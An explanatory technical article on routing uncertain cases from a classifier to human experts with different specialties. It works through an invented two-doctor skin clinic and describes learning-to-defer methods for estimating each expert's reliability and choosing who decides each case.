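# Routing cases to experts who are reliable on different categories, and the risks of uneven deferral

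## What it means to route cases to specialists

Many automated decision systems do only part of a job and leave the rest to people. Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) gives the example of content moderation, where an algorithm filters out posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate and human moderators screen the rest. *Learning to defer* is the branch of machine learning that studies how a model should divide work with people in this way. Most early work in the field assumed that the model would defer to a single person. But teams usually have several members who are good at different things, so the system has to choose whom to ask as well as when.

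The model in such a system is a *classifier*, which assigns each case to one of a fixed set of categories, or *classes*, such as diagnoses. An *expert* is a person the system can ask to decide a case, though some work, such as *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), also counts large, expensive models as experts. The system *defers* a case when it passes it to an expert instead of using the classifier's answer. The *router*, also called a rejector, gating model or assigner, decides whether to defer and to whom. *Coverage* is the share of cases that the classifier decides itself, and an expert's *domain* is the set of classes on which that expert is reliable.

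### An invented clinic

In this invented example, a skin clinic sees 1,000 cases a day. Each case has one of four diagnoses: two rashes, R1 and R2, and two growths, G1 and G2. The classifier keeps 600 cases, which makes coverage 60%, and defers the other 400, of which 320 are rashes and 80 are growths. Two doctors take the deferred cases. Dr R is right on 95% of rashes but can only guess among the four diagnoses on growths, so is right on 25% of them. Dr G is right on 95% of growths and 25% of rashes.

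If every rash goes to Dr R and every growth to Dr G, Dr R decides 304 cases correctly and Dr G decides 76, for a total of 380 out of 400. If the router sends every case to the other doctor instead, the same two people with the same skills decide 100 correctly.

Perfect routing also divides the work very unevenly. Dr R's *workload share*, the fraction of deferred cases that go to one expert, is 80%, and Dr G's is 20%. Whether Dr R can read 320 cases a day depends on Dr R's *capacity*, the number of cases an expert can decide in a given period. The doctors also differ in *case mix*, the composition of each expert's cases by class and difficulty. Each doctor is wrong on 5% of the cases in their own subject, but Dr R makes 16 mistakes a day and Dr G makes 4. They therefore differ in *error exposure*, the number and severity of the errors an expert makes as a result of the cases allocated to them.

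The usual yardstick for the whole arrangement is *system accuracy*, the share of all cases decided correctly, whoever decided them. Write *r* for the router's choice (0 for the classifier, *j* for expert *j*), *h* for the classifier's answer, *m<sub>j</sub>* for the answer of expert *j*, and *y* for the true class. With *J* experts,

$$\text{system accuracy} = P(r=0,\ h=y) + \sum_{j=1}^{J} P(r=j,\ m_j=y).$$

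Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2022), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, write the same sum for errors instead of correct decisions. In the sum for correct decisions, each term is a share of the cases multiplied by the decider's accuracy on that share. For the clinic under perfect routing, this gives 0.60*a* + 0.32 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.95, or 0.60*a* + 0.38, where *a* is the classifier's accuracy on the 600 cases it keeps. Only accuracy on the cases a decider receives matters, so under good routing the sum doesn't include Dr G's accuracy over all 400 deferred cases, which would be 39%. When some mistakes are more serious than others or experts charge fees, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, replace the count of errors with a separate cost for each expert.

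Routing cases to specialists aims for *complementarity*, where the team of people and classifier is more accurate than its best single member. Deferral can achieve this only by choosing different deciders for different cases. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) points out that, on any one case, a deferral system's expected accuracy is a weighted average of the machine's accuracy and the expert's, so it can never exceed the better of the two. For example, if the true class depends on both a vital sign that the classifier reads and a medical history that only the doctor can take, handing the case to either one leaves part of the evidence unused.

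### From rejecting cases to choosing an expert

The idea began with machines that could decline to answer. C. K. Chow studied this option in 1957, in work on recognising printed characters, and returned in 1970 to the trade-off between errors and rejections. Mozannar and Sontag summarise the framework that grew out of this work. A rejection carries a fixed penalty *c* and an error carries a penalty of 1, so the classifier should answer only when it is at least 1 − *c* confident. If the penalty for rejecting is a fifth of the penalty for a mistake, the threshold is 80%. The threshold does not depend on what happens to a rejected case afterwards.

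In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) coined the term "learning to defer" for a model that can pass cases to a particular decision-maker. They replaced the fixed penalty for passing on a case with the loss that the decision-maker would incur on it. They proved that the older scheme is the special case in which this loss is constant, as it would be for someone who never errs. Their motivating example is a model that detects melanoma but is poor at detecting the non-pigmented kind. A rule based on the model's confidence would pass those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. This argument holds regardless of the data used in the experiments, which included partly synthetic decisions because real ones were hard to obtain.

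Mozannar and Sontag then formulated the problem in the way most later papers follow, training a classifier and a rejector together to minimise the error of the whole system. Because nobody can optimise an error count directly, they used a *surrogate loss*, a smooth objective that stands in for the count. They also argued that the classifier should adapt to the expert. In their toy example, a simple classifier cannot fit both of two groups of cases, and the expert already handles one group perfectly. The system therefore makes the fewest errors when the classifier ignores that group and fits the other.

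All of this work assumed one expert. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, extended it to a group in which each person has their own "domain of expertise and biases". They observed that most pipelines in use have several people available, both to share the load and to cover different kinds of input. In 2022, Hemmer and colleagues trained a classifier and a router for a whole team. Verma and colleagues showed in the same year that this training method can learn the wrong allocation even with unlimited data, and proposed two loss functions that avoid the problem.

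### Why a confidence threshold is not enough

Sending the team every case that falls below Chow's threshold can work badly when the team includes specialists. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) studies cascades, in which a smaller model passes cases to a larger one, and the mathematics is the same if a person replaces the larger model. The best rule compares the two deciders' chances of being right on each case, whereas a threshold uses only the classifier's chance. A threshold still works if the next decider is just as reliable on one case as on another, because deferring then helps most where the classifier is weakest. If the next decider is a specialist, a threshold can send over cases on which the specialist is worse than the classifier.

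The test used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A small general model classified each picture first and could defer to a larger model, which was trained on all the dog pictures and a varying fraction of the others. When that fraction was 100%, the larger model was also a generalist, and taking its confidence into account improved little on the plain threshold. When it was 4% or 2%, the threshold sent non-dog pictures to a dog specialist, and a rule that compared the two models' confidence did significantly better by deferring only dogs. This rule needs the specialist's confidence on every picture before it can decide whether to defer. That is possible when the specialist is a model, and the result shows how much there is to gain, but a clinic could not consult a specialist on every case before deciding which ones to refer.

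Suppose the clinic's classifier has a 40% chance of being right about a difficult growth, and Dr G has gone home. A rule that defers whenever the classifier's chance of being right is below 50% sends the case to Dr R, who has a 25% chance of being right.

With both doctors present, the threshold also lacks a rule for choosing between them. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) uses the crudest rule as a baseline: keep the case if the classifier's confidence is at least 0.5, and otherwise pick an expert at random. In the clinic, choosing a doctor at random would get 240 of the 400 deferred cases right, against 380 under perfect routing. The paper's experiment used three experts built from real people's labels of small photographs, with noise added so that each was knowledgeable on only four of the ten classes. The learned router chose experts who were substantially more accurate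 on the cases they received than those picked at random. A router can therefore learn who is good at what, at least when the experimenters have created those differences.

### Interchangeable, overlapping and disjoint experts

How much the choice of expert matters depends on how much the experts' domains overlap. Experts are *interchangeable* if they are equally reliable on the same classes. Verma and colleagues simulated such a team with up to twenty copies of one expert, who is right 70% of the time on five classes and guesses on the other five. Experts with *overlapping* domains share some classes but not others. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, one pair of the three experts shares two classes, another pair shares one, and the remaining pair shares none, while one of the ten classes is in no expert's domain. *Disjoint* experts, like Dr R and Dr G, share no classes and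 do little better than chance outside their own domains.

The table compares three invented pairs of experts. Each expert is reliable on two of the four diagnoses and so, if the diagnoses are equally common, is right on 60% of cases overall. The pairs differ only in which two diagnoses each expert is reliable on.

| Pair | One expert's accuracy on R1, R2, G1, G2 | The other expert's accuracy on R1, R2, G1, G2 | Every case to the better expert for it | Every case to the worse expert for it |
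|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable | 95, 95, 25, 25 | 95, 95, 25, 25 | 60% | 60% |
| Overlapping | 95, 95, 25, 25 | 25, 95, 95, 25 | 77.5% | 42.5% |
| Disjoint | 95, 95, 25, 25 | 25, 25, 95, 95 | 95% | 25% |

The last two columns add up to 120 in every row because, on any class, the better accuracy plus the worse accuracy is the sum of the two experts' accuracies, and here that sum averages 120 across the classes. So any accuracy a pair gains from good routing is matched by an equal loss when one expert has to stand in for the other. Disjoint experts are the extreme case. They offer 35 points over either doctor alone, the most that experts of this overall skill could offer without being better than 95% or worse than guessing on some class, but a case that reaches the wrong expert is left to chance. The two reasons that Keswani and colleagues give for having several experts, sharing the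 load and covering different inputs, therefore conflict, since interchangeable experts can share any load but cover nothing new.

The 35-point figure applies when the diagnoses are equally common. Four fifths of the clinic's deferred cases are rashes, so Dr R would get 324 of the 400 right if sent everything, and perfect routing would add 56 cases, or 14 points. The clinic loses those 56 correct diagnoses each day that Dr G is away and Dr R takes the growths.

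It is much less clear how often real teams look like the bottom row. Most published experiments simulate their experts, and even simulated specialists can be less specialized than the two doctors. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes "dog experts" with non-overlapping domains of five breeds each, who are 85% accurate on their own breeds but still 75% accurate on other dogs. Such experts can passably stand in for one another on dogs, so they would not count as disjoint in the strict sense. Accuracy can vary even less across categories in human data. For the ten-class photographs, Mozannar and Sontag drew answers at random from about fifty people's labels for each picture, and this composite annotator was right on 97.8% of horses and 91.0% of cats, a gap of about seven points rather than seventy. But averaging over many lay annotators hides their individual strengths,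 and telling cats from dogs has no professional sub-specialties.

### Choosing a specialist before knowing the class

To reach 95% on its deferred cases, the clinic's router must tell which of them are rashes, but it deferred them because the classifier was unsure what they were. This problem hardly arises with a single expert, and if the experts are interchangeable, any choice will do. Liu and colleagues identify learning which expert to trust as a problem absent from the single-expert setting. The experts may well have information that would show which cases are rashes, such as a conversation with the patient, but the router must choose an expert before anyone has asked for that information.

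If the classifier cannot tell R1 from R2, the uncertainty does not affect routing, because Dr R handles both. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) build a routing method on this observation in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*. They list the labels that remain plausible for a case, so that the list contains the true label with a chosen probability, and then pick the expert with the best record on those labels alone. This tends to favour specialists when the list is short and generalists when it is long. They argue that overall accuracy can hide a specialist's strengths because it includes errors on classes that are not in question.

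The clinic has no generalist. The classifier's confidence is 50% for each of two patients. For the first, the uncertainty is between R1 and R2, and Dr R will be right 95% of the time. For the second, it is split evenly between R2 and G1, and either doctor the router picks will be right 60% of the time.

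## Measuring what each expert is reliable on

In the invented clinic, each doctor's accuracy is given as 95% on one kind of case and 25% on the other. A real clinic would have to estimate these accuracies from cases that its doctors have diagnosed and whose true diagnosis is known.

The simplest record is an accuracy table, with a row for each expert and a column for each class. The entry *a<sub>jk</sub>* is the share of class-*k* cases that expert *j* gets right. An expert's overall accuracy is a weighted average of that expert's row,

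$$\text{overall accuracy of expert } j = \sum_{k} \pi_k\, a_{jk},$$

where *π<sub>k</sub>* is the share of class *k* among the cases used for the measurement. These weights describe the case mix and have nothing to do with the expert. On the clinic's deferred cases Dr R scores 81% and Dr G 39%, and a manager who had only those two figures would send everything to Dr R. If the clinic deferred 80 rashes and 320 growths instead, the scores would swap, though neither doctor had changed.

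When cases are evenly split between categories, overall accuracy can completely hide the difference between experts. In *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines*, Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2022) simulated two experts who classify coloured points. One is right on all orange points and 20% of blue ones, and the reverse is true of the other. Half the points are orange, so both experts have an overall accuracy of 60%.

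### Which wrong answers an expert gives

An accuracy table records how often an expert is wrong but not what the expert answers instead. A *confusion matrix* records both. It has a row for each true class and a column for each possible answer, and its diagonal is the expert's row of the accuracy table. Suppose that Dr R's few mistakes on rashes all consist in naming the other rash. Dr R's matrix, in percent, is then:

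| True diagnosis | Answers R1 | Answers R2 | Answers G1 | Answers G2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 95 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| R2 | 5 | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| G1 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| G2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Dr R misdiagnoses half of the growths as rashes, which could be much more dangerous than mistaking one growth for the other. But Dr R never calls a rash a growth, so whenever Dr R answers G1 or G2, the case is certainly a growth, and the clinic could pass it on to Dr G. The 25% in the accuracy table doesn't show this.

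The router needs only the diagonal if all mistakes are equally bad and the system uses each expert's answer unchanged. The other cells matter when some mistakes are worse than others, or when the system corrects answers before using them. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) studies correction for numerical forecasts. Its example is a weather model that follows day-to-day changes in temperature well but always forecasts too high. The model's raw answers may not be worth requesting, but they become useful once the system subtracts the bias.

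### How many labels the table needs

Each cell of the table is a proportion, usually estimated from a handful of cases. Suppose an expert gets 18 out of 20 cases of a class right. The estimate is 90%, but luck could have moved it a long way. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval that works reasonably well for small samples, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

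With *n* = 20 cases, an observed share *p̂* of 0.9, and *z* = 1.96, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%.

Whether that is good enough depends on how much the experts differ. An expert who guesses and gets 5 out of 20 right has an interval from about 11% to 47%, so twenty cases are plenty to tell Dr R from Dr G on growths. Twenty are far too few for Liu and colleagues' simulated dog experts, which are only ten points better on their own breeds than on other dogs. A study would need about 250 cases per cell for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions.

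The number of cells also grows quickly. Nine experts and ten classes make 90 cells, so 20 cases per cell require 1,800 expert labels, or 200 from each expert. At 250 cases per cell, the total is 22,500. Confusion matrices are even harder to fill in, because an expert who is right on 18 of 20 cases makes only two mistakes from which to estimate the rates of nine possible wrong answers.

All nine experts can label the same 200 cases, as long as 20 of those cases belong to each class. Rare classes make this harder. If a class makes up 1% of cases, a random sample needs 2,000 cases to include 20 of that class on average, and every expert would have to label all 2,000. A clinic with at least 20 confirmed cases of the class in its archive can pick them out directly. It should also pick cases like those the router will defer. The classifier handles the easy cases, so testing the doctors on ordinary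 cases would probably overstate how well they do on the deferred ones.

### Predicting the answers an expert has not given

A table treats every case of a class alike and estimates each cell separately. Methods that need fewer labels mostly avoid this by using the content of each case, since an expert who has misread one picture may well misread similar ones.

Hemmer, Thede and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions*, do this in three steps. They first train a model on the true labels, which are available for every case, and use it to turn each picture into a list of numbers that captures its relevant features. They then train a small second model, the expertise predictor, to predict from those numbers whether the expert will be right. It learns from the few pictures the expert has labelled and from the rest. In one version, it makes a prediction for a lightly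 altered copy of an unlabelled picture and, if its confidence is high enough, learns to give the same answer for a heavily altered copy. Finally, the expertise predictor generates artificial answers to replace the expert's missing ones, and an ordinary learning-to-defer method trains on these and the real answers together.

They tested this on photographs in 20 classes with simulated experts, and on chest X-rays with the recorded answers of a real radiologist. Six expert labels per class were enough for the combined system to beat both the classifier and the expert working alone. That is 120 labels for the photographs and 12 for the X-rays, which had two classes (a single finding present or absent). On average, the system reached about 99% of the accuracy it had when trained on the expert's answers to every case.

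This figure compares total accuracy, which makes the loss look small. If a team scored 90% with full labels and its best member scored 88% alone, 99% of the team's accuracy would be 89.1%, a loss of almost half its advantage over that member. Six labels per class are also far too few to fill in a table of accuracies, since even six right out of six gives a Wilson interval from 61% to 100%. The method works with so few labels because it pools evidence across similar pictures, and because a router can often make the right choice without an exact estimate.

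Each test involved one expert at a time, so it did not show whether so few labels are enough to tell the specialists on a team apart. The method also discards information about which classes an expert confuses. When the expertise predictor predicts a mistake, it fills in a wrong class at random, which is harmless only if the expert does not regularly mistake one particular class for another. DeCCaF and the probabilistic method of Nguyen and colleagues, both designed mainly to respect workload limits, can also be used when expert labels are missing.

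### A doctor the system has never met

Hemmer and colleagues' method still must be retrained for each new expert. In *Learning to Defer to a Population*, Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024) try to avoid this. Their example is a radiologist from a neighbouring hospital who fills in during a staff shortage. Before the shift, the radiologist diagnoses a few old cases with known answers. These form a *context set*, which records each case, its true class and the radiologist's answer.

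The router learns from many experts how to use such sets. A neural network turns each entry into a list of numbers and averages these lists into a description of the expert. The router then takes this description and the new case as input. A refined version gives more weight to entries that resemble the new case, so if the case is a picture of a car, the expert's record on cars matters most. The router can adapt to a new expert without further training.

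In their main experiments, each simulated expert was perfect on one class (five for traffic signs) and had a fixed chance of being right on the others, which they varied from 10% to 95% between experiments. Ten experts took part in training, and five new experts replaced half of them for the test. The context sets held 50 cases for traffic signs and everyday photographs, and 140 for skin lesions. The gain over a system that treated everybody as the average expert was largest when the experts were most specialised, and it shrank as they became more alike. That is encouraging for teams whose members have different strengths, since the average doesn't describe any of them.

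Weighting by similarity helped most when an expert's reliability varied within a class. The test for this merged 100 kinds of picture into 20 classes and used experts who were perfect on only three of the five kinds within a class. A table of each expert's accuracy by class would have averaged over all five kinds and hidden the difference.

The experimenters tested the router only on whether to defer to a single expert, whom they picked at random for each case, and not on choosing between experts. The approach also assumes that new experts resemble those the router learned from. When an expert had no context set, the system decided almost 99% of cases itself. Tailor and colleagues consider this safe when nothing is known about the expert. In the clinic, the classifier would then decide nearly all of the 400 cases that it normally passes on because it handles them badly.

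### Asking fewer experts during training

Most training methods for teams need every expert's answer on every training case. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that asks at most one expert per case. The method assumes that the true labels are already known, so the experts' answers are needed only for information about the experts themselves.

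Their algorithm keeps a set of candidate routing rules still consistent with the evidence. For each case, it picks one expert at random and checks how much the remaining rules disagree about sending the case to that expert. The more they disagree, the more likely it is to ask the expert. It then weights the answer by 1/(*qp*), where *q* is the probability of picking that expert and *p* is the probability of asking after the pick. An answer that had a one-in-ten chance of entering the data counts ten times, so the estimates remain correct on average. Finally, it drops the rules that now look clearly worse than the best one.

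On ten public datasets, with one simulated expert per class who was perfect on that class and guessed on all others, the router was about as accurate as one trained on all the experts' answers. It used 35% to 40% as many queries on datasets with two classes, and under 30% as many on datasets with more than two.

Much of that saving comes from asking only one expert per case. With 26 experts, that rule alone caps the queries at 4% of the full number. With two experts the cap is 50%, and the choice of cases reduced the figure only to between 35% and 40%. DeSalvo and colleagues compared their algorithm with asking every expert about every case. Comparing it with asking one random expert about each case would better show what the disagreement rule contributes.

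### When the experts supply the true labels

All of these methods take the true class as given. In many workplaces, the label used as the true class comes from the same people whose competence the system measures. Keswani and colleagues call this a *closed pipeline* and give the example of a company that automates part of its hiring. The company has no suitable training data, so its employees label the first applications, and the same employees later receive the difficult ones.

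Training then rewards each expert for agreeing with the group's pooled answer. Suppose the clinic had four doctors and settled the diagnosis by majority vote, and three of them had learned from the same teacher to call G2 an R2. Those three would always agree with the recorded diagnosis, and the fourth, who is right, would seem to be wrong. The G2 cases would also be recorded in the wrong column of the table, so the records would contain no G2 and nobody could tell from them that three doctors cannot recognise it.

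Keswani and colleagues analyze a version with two groups of cases, in which each expert is always right on one group and right half the time on the other. If three quarters of the experts are weak on the same group and the system begins by choosing experts at random, its accuracy is 62.5% on that group and 87.5% on the other. They prove that further training on the pooled answers does not narrow this gap.

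Their remedy is to start from outside knowledge of which experts suit which kinds of cases. A moderator who writes in a dialect probably understands posts in that dialect, and an employee's department suggests which applicants that employee can judge. If no such knowledge is available, someone can label a small set of posts by hand and check each expert against it. The router begins with weights based on this information and then learns as before.

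Even weak knowledge of which expert was better for each colour greatly improved accuracy on the orange and blue points. When the better expert for a colour started with a score of 0.6 and the other with 0.4, one run reached 92% accuracy, compared with 60% when both started with equal scores. The gain was smaller in a test on about 25,000 Twitter posts with 40 simulated moderators. When the system had information identifying two suitable moderators for each of two dialects, it reached 82% accuracy, a figure that varied by about six points between runs, compared with 79% for a random committee.

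The outside knowledge also has to be mostly right. Keswani and colleagues show that training can discover a good expert who started with too little weight, but their proof requires accurate experts to hold more than half of the starting weight for that kind of case. A clinic that can confirm even a small sample of diagnoses by biopsy does not need that condition for the sampled cases.

### When the router stops asking

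A table that was accurate on the first day can still cause routing errors later, because a doctor's cell for a category gets new data only when the doctor is sent cases of that category. Under perfect routing, Dr R sees no growths and Dr G sees no rashes. Each doctor's recent record shows 95%, so anyone who looks only at recent records will conclude that the two are interchangeable. If Dr G spends a year learning about rashes, the table will still show 25% for Dr G on rashes.

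Bad luck at the start can do the same to a good expert. An expert who is right on 90% of a class has about an 8% chance of getting no more than three of the first five cases right. If a colleague's record stands at 80%, the router will send that class to the colleague, and the unlucky expert's record of 60% or less will stay in the table permanently. Among 90 cells with a true accuracy of 90%, about seven would begin this way. Estimates that are too high don't last, because the router sends those experts more cases and the results correct the estimates.

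The obvious remedy is to keep sending some cases at random. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* applies this to a router that learns during use and receives feedback only on whether the decider it chose was right. The system picks at random from the possible classes and the available experts on a small share of cases. As in the budgeted method, an outcome gets more weight if the system was unlikely to choose that option.

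This also lets the router adapt when experts change. In one experiment, three simulated experts classified news articles into four categories. Each began with perfect knowledge of two categories, and these shifted over time, so that the expert on the first two became the expert on the last two. The experts' availability also changed. The experts the router chose remained highly accurate on the cases they received, and the whole system's accuracy rose during the shift.

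The random share fell from one half to about 3% by the 100,000th article, for a total of roughly 6,100 random articles. The paper's general guarantee uses a slightly different schedule. With that schedule, the total excess loss compared with the best fixed routing rule, including the loss from random choices, grows in proportion to at most *T*<sup>2/3</sup> after *T* cases. Eight times as many cases therefore bring up to four times the excess loss, so the excess per case falls. But a share that shrinks towards zero suits a team whose members' skills become stable. If a doctor's skills changed in the third year, the random cases would have almost stopped by then, so a clinic that expects such changes should keep the share above some minimum.

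Montreuil and colleagues replace random cases with a bonus for uncertainty. Their system is still learning how to correct an expert's forecasts, so its early errors can make a useful expert look not worth consulting. If it stops consulting that expert, it gets no more data to improve the correction. Their router therefore scores each expert by how good the corrected forecasts could still plausibly be. Their results concern numerical forecasts, but the same idea can be applied to a table of classes if the router compares the upper ends of the Wilson intervals. For three right out of five, the upper end is 88%. For a colleague with 80 right out of 100, it is 87%, so the unlucky expert would get another case.

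Both remedies risk sending some patients to the wrong doctor. Suppose the clinic picks a doctor at random for 5% of its deferred cases, or 20 a day. It would get 12 of those right instead of 19, making seven extra mistakes a day. Dr R would see about two growths a day. If G1 and G2 are equally common, collecting 20 cases of each would take 20 days, and the clinic would make about 140 extra mistakes in that time.

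It could collect the same information by asking for second readings. The usual doctor would decide every case, and the other doctor would also read ten a day without affecting the diagnosis. That would cause no extra mistakes, but it would take time the doctors may not have.

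## Deciding who should get each case

Suppose the clinic has filled in its accuracy table and, for now, that its doctors have unlimited time. The best rule is then to give each case to whoever is most likely to be right on it, whether that is a doctor or the classifier. System accuracy is an average over cases, and without workload limits, the choice for one patient doesn't affect the choices available for the next. Picking the best decider for each case therefore also gives the highest system accuracy.

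If consultations cost money, the rule is instead to send each case to the expert with the lowest expected cost, which is the expected loss from errors plus the expert's fee (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026, *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*). If a consultation costs a tenth as much as a mistake, asking a doctor is worthwhile only when the doctor is more than ten percentage points more likely than the classifier to be right.

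### From the accuracy table to a single patient

The router has to estimate a doctor's chance of being right before the doctor has seen the patient. It can use the classifier's probabilities for the four diagnoses together with the doctor's record on each of them. Write *p<sub>k</sub>*(*x*) for the probability that case *x* belongs to class *k*. Expert *j*'s chance of being right on *x* is exactly

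$$P(m_j = y \mid x) = \sum_k p_k(x)\, P(m_j = k \mid y = k,\ x).$$

The last factor is the expert's accuracy on class-*k* cases that look like *x*, which nobody has measured. The table holds only *a<sub>jk</sub>*, the expert's average accuracy over the whole class. Putting that average in place of the last factor gives a form that a router can use:

$$P(m_j = y \mid x) \approx \sum_k p_k(x)\, a_{jk}.$$

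The classifier's own chance of being right is its largest *p<sub>k</sub>*(*x*). Both figures rely on the probabilities being *calibrated*, meaning that diagnoses to which the classifier gives 70% are correct about 70% of the time. The next section deals with the separate problem of training a classifier to give such probabilities.

The substitution assumes that an expert's errors depend only on the true class. *PLACO* (Mallela, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption explicitly, stating that a person's answer is independent of the classifier's output given the true class. It uses the sum with the full confusion matrix, so the sum predicts which answer a person will give as well as whether that answer will be right.

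### Doubt within a domain and doubt between domains

Suppose the classifier gives a patient a probability of 0.5 for R1, 0.4 for R2, and 0.05 for each growth. Dr R's chance of being right is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.88. Dr G's is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.95, or 0.32, and the classifier's is 0.50. Dr R is therefore 38 percentage points more likely to be right than the classifier. If the classifier instead splits its probability evenly between R1 and G1, each doctor has a 0.60 chance of being right, and the gain over the classifier is only 10 points.

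With these two doctors, the sum depends only on the total probability of a rash, *s*. Dr R's chance of being right is 0.25 + 0.70*s*, and Dr G's is 0.95 − 0.70*s*. The better doctor's chance is lowest when *s* is one half. It rises to 95% when the classifier puts all its probability on one domain, even if it spreads that probability over several diagnoses. The table adds two patients for whom the classifier's confidence is fairly high.

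| Probabilities of R1, R2, G1, G2 | Classifier | Dr R | Dr G | Best decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 40, 5, 5 | 50% | 88% | 32% | Dr R |
| 50, 0, 50, 0 | 50% | 60% | 60% | Either doctor |
| 90, 10, 0, 0 | 90% | 95% | 25% | Dr R |
| 90, 0, 10, 0 | 90% | 88% | 32% | Classifier |

The classifier is 90% confident in R1 for both of the last two patients, yet the clinic should defer one and keep the other.

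### Patients who are not typical of their class

The class-based sum goes wrong when some cases of a class are much harder than others for the expert. Suppose patients have already treated a tenth of rashes with a cream, and Dr R is right on 59% of those and 99% of the rest. Dr R's average is still 95%. For one patient with a treated rash, the classifier gives R1 70% and R2 30%. The router defers because the table lists Dr R's chance of being right as 95%, but for a treated rash that chance is 59%, which is lower than the classifier's 70%.

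Bary and colleagues acknowledge that their method shares this weakness. They contrast it with routers that learn from the content of each case, which could detect, for instance, that a moderator is better at judging posts in one dialect. They suggest that such differences may not matter much in many applications, since their method did well without using them. But they tested it on photographs of everyday things, and the dialect example shows that the differences can be systematic elsewhere.

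### Routing with a list of plausible diagnoses

Their method uses conformal prediction to produce the list of plausible classes. This requires a calibration set of cases with known classes that the classifier did not train on. In the simplest version, each of these cases gets a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. The method then sets a threshold so that all but a chosen share *α* of the scores are below it. For a new case, the list contains every class whose score is below the threshold, and it includes the true class with a probability of about 1 − *α*. This probability is an average over all cases, so it could be lower for hard ones.

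If the list has one entry, the classifier decides. Otherwise, the router looks up each expert's past cases, keeps those in which both the true class and the expert's answer are on the list, and picks the expert who was right on the largest share of them. Experts can join or leave without retraining, as long as new experts have a record of past cases.

The drawback is that the list doesn't record how likely each entry is. For the first patient in the table, a threshold that excludes diagnoses below 10% leaves R1 and R2, and the router correctly picks Dr R. If the threshold is low enough to admit diagnoses at 5%, all four stay on the list. The doctors then tie at 60% if the records contain equal numbers of each diagnosis, although the weighted sum puts them at 88% and 32%.

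The score can also overstate the chance that the expert will be right. When the list is R1 and G1, the router leaves out every record in which Dr R answered R2 or G2. With 100 past cases of each diagnosis and the confusion matrix from the previous section, 145 records remain, and Dr R was right in 120 of them. Dr R therefore scores 83% but will be right on only 60% of such patients.

Bary and colleagues tested the method on two collections of photographs with labels from real people. CIFAR10-H has 10,000 small photographs in ten classes, and 2,571 people each labelled 200 of them. ImageNet16-H has 1,200 photographs in 16 classes, labelled by 145 people. For each photograph, the router could choose only among the people who had labelled it, about fifty in CIFAR10-H and six or seven in ImageNet16-H.

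On CIFAR10-H, the best version was 99.57% accurate, compared with 92.39% for its classifier alone and 98.95% for always asking the person with the best overall record. On ImageNet16-H, the best version was 99.40% accurate, compared with 99.14% for its classifier alone. This second result is weak evidence about routing, because the system consulted people on only about 4 of 200 test photographs. The people had also labelled versions distorted by noise, while the classifier saw clean ones. Both results use whichever value of *α* gave the highest accuracy, but a clinic would have to choose the value in advance.

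The paper claims up to 11 times less load on the experts, measured by the average number of questions per person consulted. That average fell from about 49, when the system always asked the person with the best record, to about 4. The total number of questions fell much less, from 9,000 to roughly 5,600. Most of the reduction in load came from spreading the questions over about 1,300 people instead of about 180, which a clinic with only two doctors could not do.

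The experiment also relied on good records. Each person's confusion matrix came from all of that person's other labels, about 20 per class on CIFAR10-H. When the researchers used fewer labels, accuracy fell, and in one set-up it dropped below the best-record benchmark at around 15 per class. The benchmark kept its full records, which put the method at a disadvantage, but a new team would also be short of records.

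### Using a doctor's answer as evidence

For the patient split between R1 and G1, deferral throws away something the clinic knows. If Dr R answers G2, the clinic records G2, although the classifier has ruled it out. The alternative is to treat the doctor's answer as evidence and let the system combine it with the classifier's probabilities. Write *C<sub>j</sub>*(*m* | *k*) for the chance that expert *j* answers *m* when the true class is *k*, which is a cell of that expert's confusion matrix. If the errors are independent once the true class is fixed, Bayes' rule gives

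$$P(y = k \mid x,\ \text{answers}) = \frac{p_k(x)\prod_j C_j(m_j \mid k)}{\sum_l p_l(x)\prod_j C_j(m_j \mid l)}.$$

The product has one factor for each expert consulted. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers developed the version for one person in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021), and Mallela and colleagues use the version for several people.

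Suppose the clinic asks both doctors about this patient. When a case is outside their own subject, each doctor guesses evenly among all four diagnoses. Within their subject, each is wrong 5% of the time, with those mistakes spread evenly over the other three diagnoses. The best combination of their answers is then right 85% of the time, compared with 60% for either doctor alone. This rises to 86% if their wrong answers within their own subject are always another diagnosis from that subject, as in Dr R's confusion matrix.

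Combining the answers takes two consultations, but nearly all of the gain comes from the first. If the clinic asks only Dr R, and records R1 when Dr R says R1 and G1 when Dr R says anything else, it will be right on 95% of the patients with R1 and 75% of those with G1, which is 85% again. Dr R cannot diagnose growths, but once the classifier has narrowed the possibilities to R1 and G1, Dr R's failure to name R1 is good evidence for G1. Even if the classifier's split is 60 to 40, the second answer adds less than a percentage point. For the patient whose diagnosis is mainly uncertain between the two rashes, combining the answers never improves on Dr R's alone, and the chance of a correct diagnosis stays at 88%.

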